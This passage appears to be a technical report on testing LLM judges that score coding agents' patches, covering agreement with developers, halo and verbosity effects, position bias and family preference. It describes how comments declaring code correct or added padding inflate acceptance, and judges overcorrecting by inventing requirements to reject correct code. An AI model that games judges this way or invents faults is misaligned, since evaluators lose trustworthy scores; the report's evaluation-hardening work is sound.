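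*Trace2Eval* also reports that the judge agreed with the reference on whether a score was zero or above zero 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for people. The paper treats this as support for partly replacing human scoring. The support is weak if few pieces of work deserved a zero, because a judge that never gave a zero would also have agreed with the reference most of the time. On the full scale, the judge's kappa with the reference averaged only 0.17 across all dimensions, while the two people averaged 0.54.

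A code review study gives a different picture. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, used 18 judges, each counting the problems of one kind in a patch. Two researchers with more than eight years of Java experience counted the same problems in 100 patches, and the study correlated each judge's counts with the researchers' average. The correlations ranged from 0.395 to 0.684:

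- Agreement was highest on formatting (0.684), comment quality (0.675) and the readability of names (0.654).
- It was lower on the readability of the code's logic (0.491).
- It was lowest on programming conventions (0.408), redundancy (0.401), extensibility (0.398) and semantic correctness (0.395).

The study describes this range as moderate to strong agreement. But the researchers' counts explain only about 47% of the variation in the judge's counts at the highest correlation (0.684² = 0.47), and about 16% at the lowest.

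The two studies' readability results seem to conflict because they measured different things. A reviewer can point to a confusing name, but a general readability score also requires deciding how much each fault matters. Correctness was the hardest dimension in the code review study but one of the easier ones for the two people in *Trace2Eval*, who could consider evidence from running the code.

Judges agree with human reviewers much more closely when they apply explicit rules. *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects, used a judge to decide whether submissions broke stated requirements, such as a ban on certain library headers. The judge matched the reviewers' majority verdict 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. *ProjDevBench* also reports a strong correlation between the judge's and the reviewers' readability scores, but this again doesn't show whether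 they would set the same pass mark.

These results suggest that model judges agree with human developers well on explicit rules, moderately on whether a fix is valid (when the judge has a carefully edited rubric), and least on broad design qualities and overall readability.

### How human disagreement limits the result

Even a perfect judge can't agree fully with people who disagree with one another. Suppose half the patches in a sample are acceptable, and two reviewers each mislabel 10% of them at random. The reviewers would agree with each other 82% of the time, for a kappa of 0.64. A perfect judge would agree with each reviewer 90% of the time, for a kappa of 0.80. Under these assumptions, a perfect judge's kappa with one reviewer is the square root of the kappa between the two reviewers.

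This gives a rough way to tell a weak judge from noisy labels. The two people in *Trace2Eval* had an average kappa of 0.17 on code quality, so a perfect judge might have reached about 0.41 with each of them, while the actual judge reached 0.07. The calculation is approximate because the scores had three levels and weren't evenly spread, but human disagreement probably doesn't explain all of the shortfall.

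Reviewers may also disagree without either being mistaken, because they want different things. METR's maintainers, for example, accepted only 68% of the golden patches they reviewed. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) argues that qualities such as good design and maintainability have no single correct rating, so agreement measures can mislead when they assume there is one. In such cases, the judge may be better used to predict what share of maintainers would accept a patch than to match a forced consensus.

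When human raters disagree too much, their labels can't show whether the judge works well. *VeeReview* (2026) tested an automated tool that checks whether agents' pull requests pair each kind of design work with suitable tests. The researchers had set a minimum kappa of 0.61 for the human raters in advance, but the raters reached only 0.154. The tool also failed its agreement test, matching the final labels between 4% and 60% of the time depending on the category. Because the human labels were so inconsistent, it is hard to tell how much of this failure was due to the tool. A team should therefore measure agreement between its reviewers on a small pilot before paying for the full set of labels.

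Comparing the judge with individual people helps put its score in context. In the Google study, the raters' average kappa with the consensus was 0.76, and the judge's was 0.57. That comparison favours the raters because each of them helped form the consensus. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) avoids this problem by leaving out one person at a time and comparing how well the judge and that person match everyone else. The judge passes if it does better than at least half of the people, after an allowance for its lower cost.

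That test requires the same people to label every item, which is impractical if each maintainer knows only one project. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement and reports that about 100 items are often enough. Passing either test shows that the judge is a reasonable substitute for one reviewer, but the judge may still be a poor guide to whether a patch is mergeable if the reviewers are inconsistent.

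*An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) found that, on average, its judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another on generated code and program repairs, but much less well on code summaries.

### Why a judge with a high kappa can misrank agents

Most evaluations use a judge to compare agents, and a judge can agree well with people overall but still put the agents in the wrong order. Take an invented test with 100 patches from each of two agents:

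| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that developers accept | 40 | 30 |
| Acceptable patches that the judge accepts | 40 | 30 |
| Unacceptable patches that the judge accepts | 6 | 21 |
| Judge's score | 46 | 51 |

The judge agrees with developers on 173 of the 200 patches, and its kappa of 0.73 is higher than those of the three judges compared earlier. But it ranks agent B first, even though developers accept ten more patches from agent A, because it accepts 30% of agent B's bad patches and only 10% of agent A's. If it had accepted the same share for both, it would have understated the gap between the agents but ranked them correctly. A team can correct scores for a judge's known error rates, but applying a single correction to all agents wouldn't fix this ranking.

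Research on other kinds of output shows that agreement with people can vary widely between judges. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges' rankings of nine systems with a ranking based on human votes. Two judges each ordered about two of the 36 pairs of systems differently from people, while the worst judge ordered about 15 differently. A majority vote of the five judges did no better than the best single judges.

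A judge with a moderate kappa can still rank systems well, since random errors partly cancel out over many items. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which evaluates coding agents that work through conversation, used a judge to rate the coherence and naturalness of the dialogues. For coherence, the judge's kappa with people was 0.51, and it still ordered 84.3% of the pairs of systems correctly. For naturalness, the judge's kappa was 0.70, and it ordered every pair correctly.

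High agreement with experts on one step of the grading does not ensure that a benchmark's final scores will match their judgment. In *CodeReviewBench* (2026), a judge decides whether a code review tool's suggestions match changes that developers later made. Experts agreed with 85.6% of its decisions (kappa 0.71). But the rank correlation between the benchmark's precision scores for 11 tools and experts' ratings of the tools' comments was only 0.69. Even if the judge matched suggestions to changes well, developers' changes are an imperfect guide to whether a comment was right.

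A high rank correlation can overstate how well a judge tells systems apart. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), discussing search systems, points out that a high correlation is easier to achieve when the comparison includes more systems of widely varying quality, even if the judge can't separate the best ones. A coding judge that places a 2024 model below a 2026 model may still be unable to order the three leading agents, which is usually what leaderboard readers want to know.

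The direct check is to calculate the judge's false accept and false reject rates separately for each agent, but this takes more labels than most studies collect. The Google judge's 31% false accept rate, based on 71 invalid patches, has a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 42%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the invented example, 10% against 30%, a study would need roughly 60 unacceptable patches from each agent.

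## Checking whether the judge mistakes tidy code for correct code

A judge may accept more bad patches from one agent than from another because that agent's code looks better, treating clear names, short functions and confidently worded comments as evidence that the code works. Conversely, a judge asked only about readability or design may give a lower score because it has detected a bug. Psychologists call it a halo effect when an impression of one quality affects the rating of another.

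Mistaking tidy code for correct code matters most when an evaluation reports correctness and quality as separate scores, because readers will treat them as separate evidence. If both scores partly measure how tidy the code looks, an agent that writes neat but broken code gets credit for its neatness twice. Running tests first, as FrontierCode does, removes the broken patches that the tests can catch. Broken patches that pass the tests still reach the judge, and METR's maintainers found bugs in patches that had passed every test.

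Both kinds of influence appear in ordinary code. *DevBench* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, reports 19 cases where human annotators noticed a subtle logic error in well-formed code, such as an off-by-one boundary, and the judge did not penalise it. Mittal and colleagues found that GPT-5 gives function more weight than developers do in its overall preferences. A judge with that tendency could easily let function affect a score meant for style.

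### Changing how code looks without changing what it does

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, edited programs in ways that left their behaviour unchanged, then asked judges whether the programs were correct. They used 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect submission, and the researchers removed all existing comments before making six kinds of edit. These are the results for GPT-4o on Python, converted from the published accuracies:

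| Edit | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment declaring the code correct | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Variable names replaced with 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| Comment implying a novice author | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| One unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% |

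The edits mainly changed how often GPT-4o accepted programs, correct or not. Without edits, it accepted correct programs 48 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, and with each edit the gap was between 43 and 51 points. But a benchmark counts accepted patches, so an agent that habitually declares its own code correct would still score higher.

All six judges were susceptible. A comment declaring the code correct affected the open-weight models most. With it, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 83% of correct Python programs, up from 49%, and 42% of incorrect ones, up from 17%. Comments that misdescribed the task almost always made judges reject more programs, and changed accuracy by an average of 15.3 points across all judges and languages. The average change was 5.6 points for claims of inexperience, 4.3 for random names and 3.1 for an unused function. Claims of expertise had small and inconsistent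 effects. Results were similar across the five languages, and larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones.

Random names make a program harder to read, yet they usually made judges more lenient, so this experiment doesn't show that judges prefer tidy code. Single-letter random names made Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Adding eight unused functions raised its acceptance of incorrect programs from 36.5% to 53.4%. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge may take long names as a sign of sophistication. Length can also bias comparisons between two answers.

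Some of the edits also introduce real defects. A maintainer would want a misleading comment or an unused function removed, so a quality judge should object to them. These defects are irrelevant only when the judge is assessing whether the program works.

As a remedy, Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before scoring. The average shift fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on incorrect programs but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. The judge's accuracy on unedited code also dropped, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

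*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for names in code. When the researchers replaced a program's names with placeholders or names borrowed from unrelated code, models generally became worse at tasks such as matching the program to its description, and their answers often matched what the borrowed names suggested. Neither the prompt changes nor the fine-tuning they tried removed the problem, but they tested only older models, such as GPT-4o mini.

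A builder could hide comments from the judge that decides correctness, because the two largest effects in Moon and colleagues' study came from comments. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. Jiang and colleagues found that removing comments lowered the average accuracy of 12 judges from 70.3% to 69.3%. The quality judge would still need the comments because it also grades documentation.

### Newer models

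In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on the different task of finding security vulnerabilities. They kept the code fixed and changed the text around it. For C and C++, they used 435 vulnerable and 435 safe samples.

The stated author's reputation affected GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro much less than the five open-weight models. When code was attributed to a low-prestige author instead of a high-prestige one, the share of C and C++ vulnerabilities found changed by less than 5 percentage points for those three models and by 11 to 46 points for the open-weight models. On Java, one of the changes for Claude was almost 10 points.

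A small average shift can hide larger effects on individual samples. Claude found 12 vulnerabilities only when told that a junior developer had written the code, and 15 others only when told that the author was a principal security engineer. These differences nearly cancelled out. A builder should therefore measure the average shift and also count the verdicts that change in each direction.

The wording of the task mattered more. Detection rose by 6 to 21 points for the three newer proprietary models when the prompt asked for violations of secure coding guidelines instead of compliance with them, or stressed the consequences of missing a vulnerability instead of those of raising a false alarm. False alarms rose by similar amounts, so the models were flagging more code without getting better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

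Shahriar and colleagues also told the models that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code as either vulnerable or safe. When told "vulnerable" rather than "safe", Claude caught 28 percentage points more of the vulnerabilities but also wrongly flagged 32 points more of the safe samples. For GPT-5.2, both rates were about 10 points lower. These results are a good reason not to tell a quality judge whether a patch passed its tests.

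These results are only indirect evidence about correctness judging. The models were also close to guessing on this task, because only about half of the C and C++ samples they flagged in the author experiment were vulnerable, the same share as in the whole set. A judge that can work out the answer from the code may be harder to influence. But *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) found that claims of authority and other prompt cues shifted comparisons of code, including those by a GPT-based judge.

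### Rejecting code that meets its requirements

A judge can also wrongly reject correct code, which Jin and Chen (2026) call overcorrection in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They took more than 700 short programming tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks and paired each correct solution with a buggy version. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirements. One prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest also asked for a corrected program if the verdict was no.

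These are the results on HumanEval for three of the models, measured against the benchmark's labels:

| Judge | What the prompt requested | Correct code rejected | Buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | Verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | Verdict, explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict and explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% |
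| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict, explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict | 25.6% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict and explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict, explanation and fix | 34.1% | 5.5% |

For GPT-4o, the fullest prompt prevented the few false accepts but nearly tripled the false rejects. Its average accuracy on correct and buggy code fell from about 86% to 63%. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest judge tested, but Claude rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP solutions even when asked only for a verdict. Mistral Small, however, became more lenient on HumanEval when it had to explain its verdict, accepting more correct and more buggy programs.

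Complaints about style caused few of these rejections. The researchers sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code and classified 48% as claims of a logic error, often without an example of a failing input. They classified another 14% as added requirements that weren't in the task, 13% as claims of a boundary error, and 12% as misreadings of the specification. The main problem was therefore invented faults, which better-looking code wouldn't necessarily have prevented.

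GPT-4o looks lenient in Moon and colleagues' experiment, where it accepted 37% of incorrect Python programs, and strict in Jin and Chen's. The prompts and the code both differed. Moon and colleagues used incorrect contest submissions by human programmers, while Jin and Chen used short functions with known bugs, which are probably easier to find. A builder can't assume that a model that was lenient or strict on another dataset will be the same on patches.

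Jin and Chen reduced overcorrection by running the judge's proposed fix alongside the original program. Their filter overturns the rejection if both pass the tests and behave the same way, or if only the original passes. On average, false rejects fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, with small increases in false accepts for most models. But the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which the correct solutions were certain to pass. A team with equally good tests wouldn't need a judge to decide correctness. When tests cover less, comparing the two programs could still show that an objection makes no difference to behaviour.

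### How well judges tell right code from wrong

*CodeJudgeBench*, a benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, has 5,352 pairs of right and wrong answers to tasks that involve writing code, repairing it or writing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 26 judges, choosing the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was nearly perfect on the easy pairs but scored only 62% to 69% on the hard ones, depending on the task. Part of this gap results from how the researchers defined difficulty, which was by how many leading judges got a pair right.

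The judges' accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. When 12 judges compared solutions without any surrounding text, they averaged 79% on code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on code by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style or formatting may influence the judges, but stronger models may also make subtler mistakes. Either way, the gap is another reason to validate a judge on code from the agents it will score. The judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current models would probably score higher on the same pairs.

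A later benchmark separates function from quality. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) rated 1,962 programs from 0 to 5 by how much work each needed before deployment. Programs rated 3 to 5 work and differ only in how much cleanup they need. Programs rated 1 or 2 have bugs, and those rated 0 are fundamentally flawed.

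The researchers tested several judging methods with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple judge scored 0.35 to 0.40 at recognising programs that worked. The judges scored only 0.05 to 0.15 at recognising which working programs were also well written. If a judge detects working code moderately well but barely detects quality, its overall score will mostly reflect whether the code works, even if it is called a quality score.

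Simple measures of textual similarity to a reference solution did better on quality, at 0.25 to 0.33. The comparison favours these measures because the researchers made the messy programs by editing good ones, so a less similar program had often received more damaging edits.

### A 2×2 check

A builder can measure how tidiness affects the judge's correctness ratings, and how correctness affects its tidiness ratings, by giving it four versions of the same solution: correct and clean, correct and messy, incorrect and clean, and incorrect and messy. Golden patches are a convenient starting point once a developer has confirmed that they are correct and readable.

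Wang and colleagues list edits that make code messy without changing its behaviour, such as replacing descriptive names with single letters, putting in unexplained numbers, duplicating code instead of calling a helper, and nesting conditions more deeply. They also list edits that introduce a bug without making the code look worse, such as shifting a boundary by one, swapping an operator, or replacing a deep copy with a shallow one. Whoever builds the test should put the same bug in the clean and the messy version, then run all four versions and have a developer confirm that the bug hasn't made the code less readable.

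The judge answers two questions about each version in separate calls: whether it works, and how well written it is, leaving aside whether it works. The results might look like this invented example:

| Version | Judged to work | Average quality score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, clean | 90% | 80 |
| Correct, messy | 75% | 50 |
| Incorrect, clean | 45% | 68 |
| Incorrect, messy | 20% | 42 |

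Each effect is the average of two differences:

- Correctness changes the verdict on whether the code works by ((90 − 45) + (75 − 20)) / 2 = 50 points. This is the effect the builder wants.
- Tidiness changes the same verdict by ((90 − 75) + (45 − 20)) / 2 = 20 points. It should be close to zero.
- Tidiness changes the quality score by ((80 − 50) + (68 − 42)) / 2 = 28 points, which is also wanted.
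- Correctness changes the quality score by ((80 − 68) + (50 − 42)) / 2 = 10 points. It should be close to zero if the rubric defines quality as readability and design alone.

In the separate rows, this judge accepts 45% of the clean buggy versions and 20% of the messy ones, so tidiness more than doubles its false accept rate. Suppose two agents each solve half of their tasks, but one always writes clean code and the other always writes messy code. The judge would accept 67.5% of the first agent's patches and 47.5% of the second's, a 20-point gap even though the agents are equally successful.

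Using four versions of each task makes the check more precise because the builder can compare verdicts within a task. Suppose the judge accepts only the clean version of 30 out of 100 buggy solutions, and only the messy version of 5. The acceptance rate is then 25 points higher for clean versions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 35. The builder should also run the judge twice on identical code, since some verdicts will change at random.

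This check should use the same prompt as the real evaluation. If the prompt asks for explanations or fixes, the row for correct, clean code will show whether the judge is overcorrecting. Adding a version of each solution with a comment that declares the code correct can test whether such comments sway the judge.

### When the answer key is wrong

Most of these studies use tests to decide which code is correct, and tests can be wrong. OpenAI examined this problem in its July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and agents' attempts for the benchmark's 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then ran tests and read the repositories for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed every flagged task.

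The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither group reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so some faults may remain. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation after the audit. A commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently audited the whole set and considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

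When tests are too strict, a judge that correctly accepts working code appears to have made a false accept. When tests cover too little, a judge that correctly rejects incomplete code appears to be overcorrecting. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%, so careful reviewers disagree about how common it is.

Suppose the tests pass 100 patches, 10 of which are broken, and fail another 100, 20 of which work. A perfect judge would disagree with the tests on 30 patches. If the test results were treated as correct, the judge would have a false reject rate of 10%, a false accept rate of 20% and an accuracy of 85%. A worse judge that had learned to predict the test results could score higher.

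The 2×2 check partly avoids this problem, because the builder put the bug in and can show an input that makes the program give the wrong result. For patches from real agents, a developer should examine the cases where the judge and the tests disagree, without knowing which accepted the patch. The developer should also examine a random sample of the cases where they agree. Correcting only the disagreements would make the judge look better than it is, because it would miss every patch that both got wrong.

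## Testing for the effects of answer order and length

A patch's position in the prompt and its length can also affect a judge's verdict. Position bias is a tendency to choose the first or second of two candidates because of where it appears in the prompt. Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer code, comments or explanations even when they are no better than shorter ones.

Position bias affects pairwise judging and any format that ranks several patches in one prompt. A pointwise prompt contains only one patch, so there is no order to swap. Verbosity bias can affect all of these formats, although it probably affects a narrow yes-or-no judgment less than an overall score.

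Researchers first studied the effects of answer order and length in chatbots. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that both affected the judge's choices, and they counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders. Later work, reviewed in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), found that GPT-4 favoured longer answers over shorter ones of comparable quality. One analysis attributed most of the longer answers' advantage to the extra information they contained.

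### Bias in the Loop

For *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao and colleagues used CodeJudgeBench's pairs of right and wrong answers: 2,103 for code generation, 2,409 for code repair and 840 for test generation. The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and an unspecified GPT model. Both Qwen models judged the pairs in both orders.

The researchers then added short notes to the prompt and left the code unchanged. In separate runs, the notes claimed that the first answer:

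- followed an expert handbook, or had a style that 90% of developers preferred
- included step-by-step reasoning, or concentrated on the final result
- had rich formatting and trivia, or a confident tone
- came from a minority group, a well-known model or the judge's own model family
- was a refined revision, or was extended and highly detailed.

This table shows accuracy when the right answer came first, then when it came second:

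| Judge and task | No note | First answer "refined" | First answer "extended" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, code generation | 68% / 75% | 77% / 65% | 58% / 80% |
| Qwen3-4B, code repair | 74% / 80% | 84% / 68% | 69% / 81% |
| Qwen3-4B, test generation | 58% / 71% | 58% / 70% | 43% / 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code generation | 61% / 44% | 87% / 17% | 30% / 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code repair | 67% / 49% | 88% / 20% | 51% / 62% |
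| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, test generation | 62% / 38% | 88% / 13% | 25% / 75% |

Without a note, Qwen3-4B did better when the right answer came second, and Qwen2.5-Coder did better when it came first. The notes had much larger effects on Qwen2.5-Coder. When a note called the first answer's tone confident and the second's hesitant, the model chose the first answer in more than 90% of code-generation pairs, whether it was right or wrong.

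Both models became less likely to choose the first answer when the note about length called it extended and the other concise, which is the opposite of verbosity bias. But the answers themselves didn't get longer, so the experiment doesn't show how judges react to longer code.

Qwen3-4B was swayed most on hard pairs. In code repair, calling a wrong first answer "refined" lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points on easy pairs and 18 on hard ones. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy fell by about 30 points on both.

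Zhao and colleagues also measured consistency by giving each judge the same prompt twice. Without a note, Qwen3-4B repeated its verdict on 84% of code-generation pairs, 91% of code-repair pairs and 71% of test-generation pairs. For test generation, its consistency fell from 86% on easy pairs to 59% on hard ones. Qwen2.5-Coder repeated only 59%, 66% and 50% of its verdicts on the three tasks. The note about a confident tone raised these figures to 86%, 87% and 81%, but the greater consistency didn't make Qwen2.5-Coder more accurate. Its accuracy, averaged over both orders, didn't improve on any task and fell from 58% to 53% on code repair.

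Results from the two Qwen models are weak evidence about the judges people use now. Qwen2.5-Coder was close to guessing even without a note, so a note could easily change its verdict. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict only 44% of the time, and the accuracy figures cover only those verdicts.

The GPT results would be more relevant, but they differ from Qwen3-4B's in an unexplained pattern. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT's accuracy only with the right answer first, to save money. They report 80.0% for code generation without a note, 89.2% with "refined" and 70.0% with "extended". On hard pairs, the figures are 60.2%, 75.0% and 45.8%. Under every note, GPT's overall accuracy is higher than Qwen3-4B's by exactly 12.48 points for code generation, 8.50 for code repair and 19.03 for test generation. The gaps at each difficulty level are also constant, except where GPT's figure stops at exactly 97.50%.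 Separate runs of two models wouldn't normally produce this pattern. GPT's overall consistency, at 85%, 93% and 70% without a note, is also within 2.5 points of Qwen3-4B's under every note. These figures shouldn't count as evidence about GPT until the researchers explain the match.

### Order effects in stronger judges

When Jiang and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in CodeJudgeBench, the judges' accuracy changed by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate when the right answer came first in code generation but second in code repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro was affected least. A bias measured on one task may therefore not hold on another.

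Mittal and colleagues showed their judges each pair in both orders and compared the verdicts with choices developers had made in real work. On code edits, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the developer on 54% of the pairs where its verdict was stable, but its overall accuracy was 39%. The overall figure appears to count reversals as errors, which would mean about 28% of the pairs had a reversed or unusable verdict. GPT-5's figures imply about 24%. Discarding reversals didn't produce a good judge, because even the stable verdicts were barely better than guessing.

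Newer models can still be close to guessing when patches are hard to tell apart. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed 700 pairs of bug-introducing patches to GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each pair had one patch from a project's history and one made for the benchmark. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the more realistic patch. Their accuracy was about 52%. When the researchers added conspicuous artifacts to the artificial patches in 100 pairs, accuracy rose to 92.0% and 84.5%. The models judged realism rather than quality. A judge this unsure may be more easily swayed by order, but these accuracy figures don't measure that.

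Reversals on close pairs may do little harm to a ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that add most to measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering the ranking people would give.

### How to test for position bias

The builder runs every pair twice, swapping the order of the patches the second time and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the judge picks the same patch both times, that patch wins, but if it switches to the other patch, the pair counts as a tie.

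Suppose agents X and Y each submit a patch for 100 tasks. X's patch wins in both orders on 45 tasks, Y's wins in both orders on 25, and the verdict reverses on 30. In 24 of the reversals the judge chose whichever patch came first, and in the other six it chose whichever came second. X's win rate depends on what the builder does with the reversals:

| Treatment | X's win rate |
|---|---|
| Count each reversal as a tie, worth half a win | 60% |
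| Drop the reversals | 64% (45 of 70) |
| Count only wins in both orders, out of 100 | 45% |
| Run one order only, with X always first | 69% |
| Run one order only, with X always second | 51% |

Treating reversals as ties is the best default because it keeps every task and gives neither agent an advantage from its position. But it can understate a real difference. If the judge slightly preferred X's patch on some of the 30 reversed tasks but had a stronger position bias, counting those tasks as ties hides that preference. The builder should therefore publish the wins, losses and reversals (45, 25 and 30) along with the 60%.

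The number of reversals doesn't by itself measure position bias, because a judge that is unsure may change its answer at random. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, give a simple way to see this. Suppose a judge ignores order and picks its preferred patch with probability *p* each time. The chance of a reversal is then:

R = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is never more than 50%, so a higher rate is a sign that order matters. A lower rate could come from noise, position bias or both. Noise alone would produce the 30% in the example if *p* were about 0.82.

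The direction of the reversals is more informative. If they came from noise alone, about half would favour the patch shown first and half the patch shown second. A split as uneven as 24 to 6 would happen by chance about once in 700 times, so this judge almost certainly favours whichever patch it sees first.

The builder can also rerun some pairs in the same order to see how often the verdict changes without a swap. In a test of judges for image editing, *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) found that one model reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap, but 10.5% when the prompt was repeated exactly. *mimeo* (2026) points out that chance agreement depends on how often the judge uses each verdict, so the 50% limit no longer applies if the judge can call a tie.

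### How to test for verbosity bias

The direct way to test for a length effect is to pad patches whose quality developers have already assessed. The builder can add comments that repeat what the code does, unnecessary intermediate variables or an unused helper function, then run the tests to confirm that the patch still works. Added comments and added code should go into separate versions of the patch, since the judge may react to them differently. A pointwise judge grades the original and the padded patch separately, and a pairwise judge compares them in both orders.

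The padded version should never be rated above the original on quality, so a higher score or acceptance rate is evidence of verbosity bias. A small drop in score isn't a fault in the judge, because a maintainer would probably want the extra material removed.

Each patch should be tested with several amounts of padding. Moon and colleagues found that adding one unused function did not consistently raise or lower scores, but scores rose as they added more. They suggest that a single odd function may lower the judge's confidence in the code, which cancels out the benefit of length.

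A second set of patches should be shorter because something useful is missing, such as a test or the handling of an edge case. A judge that favours the complete patch but not the padded one can distinguish useful material from filler, while one that favours both may simply be following length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used this combination of tests on general chat. Claude came closest to making the distinction, while at least three of the five judges favoured the padded answers.

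Artificial padding may not resemble what agents write, so the builder should also compare unpadded patches of similar length. Suppose agent X wins 60% of all pairs but only 51% of pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%. The judge may be rewarding X for length, or X's longer patches may do more. The matched pairs may also come from simpler tasks, where the agents differ less.

Developers' labels can help separate these explanations. The builder can check whether the judge accepts long patches more often than short ones, first among patches that developers rejected and then among those they accepted. If the judge still accepts long patches more often when the developers' verdict is the same, verbosity bias is the more likely cause. The builder should count lines of source code, tests and documentation separately, because agents' extra lines are often tests and documentation.

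### When length should affect the score

A longer patch takes more work to review and maintain, and may contain changes nobody asked for. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) compared agents' successful patches with the human solutions, leaving out newly added files. For every model, more than 15% of the patches were over 1.5 times as long as the human version, and this share tended to be higher for newer models. In the code review data described in *TrustChain-Review* (2026), the median change that drew a reviewer's comment was about twice as long as the median change that didn't. That could be because longer changes are worse or because they give reviewers more to comment on.

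A patch can also be longer because it adds tests for the new behaviour, updates every caller or fixes the same bug in a neighbouring function. If a maintainer would require that work, the patch should score higher than a shorter one that omits it.

A statistical correction that removes all effect of length can therefore make the scores less accurate. It would lower the score of an agent that writes the required tests and remove the penalty for one that rewrites 50 lines to fix three. A better correction would leave length with the same effect on the scores as it has on developers' verdicts, which may not be zero. For example, Mittal and colleagues found that developers preferred shorter explanations in coding chats while judges preferred longer ones, so a judge with no length preference would still have differed from the developers.

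*Learning to Commit* (2026) uses a script to measure how much each patch's length differs from the reference solution's, and reports this separately from two judges' verdicts. Readers can then see whether an agent that wins on quality also writes much larger patches.

### What the usual remedies fix

Randomizing the order stops one agent from always getting the favoured position. In the example with 30 reversals, it would give X an expected win rate of 60%, the same as counting reversals as ties. But the measured rate would usually fall between about 55% and 65% by chance, and the builder wouldn't know which verdicts depended on order. Running both orders takes twice as many judgements but avoids this noise. Neither method reduces verbosity bias.

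Pointwise grading removes the effect of answer order, but Moon and colleagues' padding experiment shows that length can still affect the scores. Pointwise grading also makes small differences between patches harder to detect, because many patches get the same score.

The two Qwen models had position biases in opposite directions, and combining the verdicts of several judges can cancel out such biases. But a vote doesn't remove a bias that the judges share, and both Qwen models tended to favour an answer when a note described it as refined. The builder should therefore run the swap and padding tests on each judge before combining their verdicts.

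## Testing whether a judge favours code from its own model family

The companies whose models power the leading coding agents also supply most of the models used as judges. A judge shows self-preference if it overrates its own outputs, and family preference if it overrates those of other models in its developer's line, as when one Claude model overrates another's code. Either bias would raise some agents' scores for reasons unrelated to the quality of their patches.

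### Separating bias from better code

A judge may prefer its own code because that code is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model comparing its own output with a much weaker model's could correctly choose its own every time, and early measures would have counted this as extreme self-preference.

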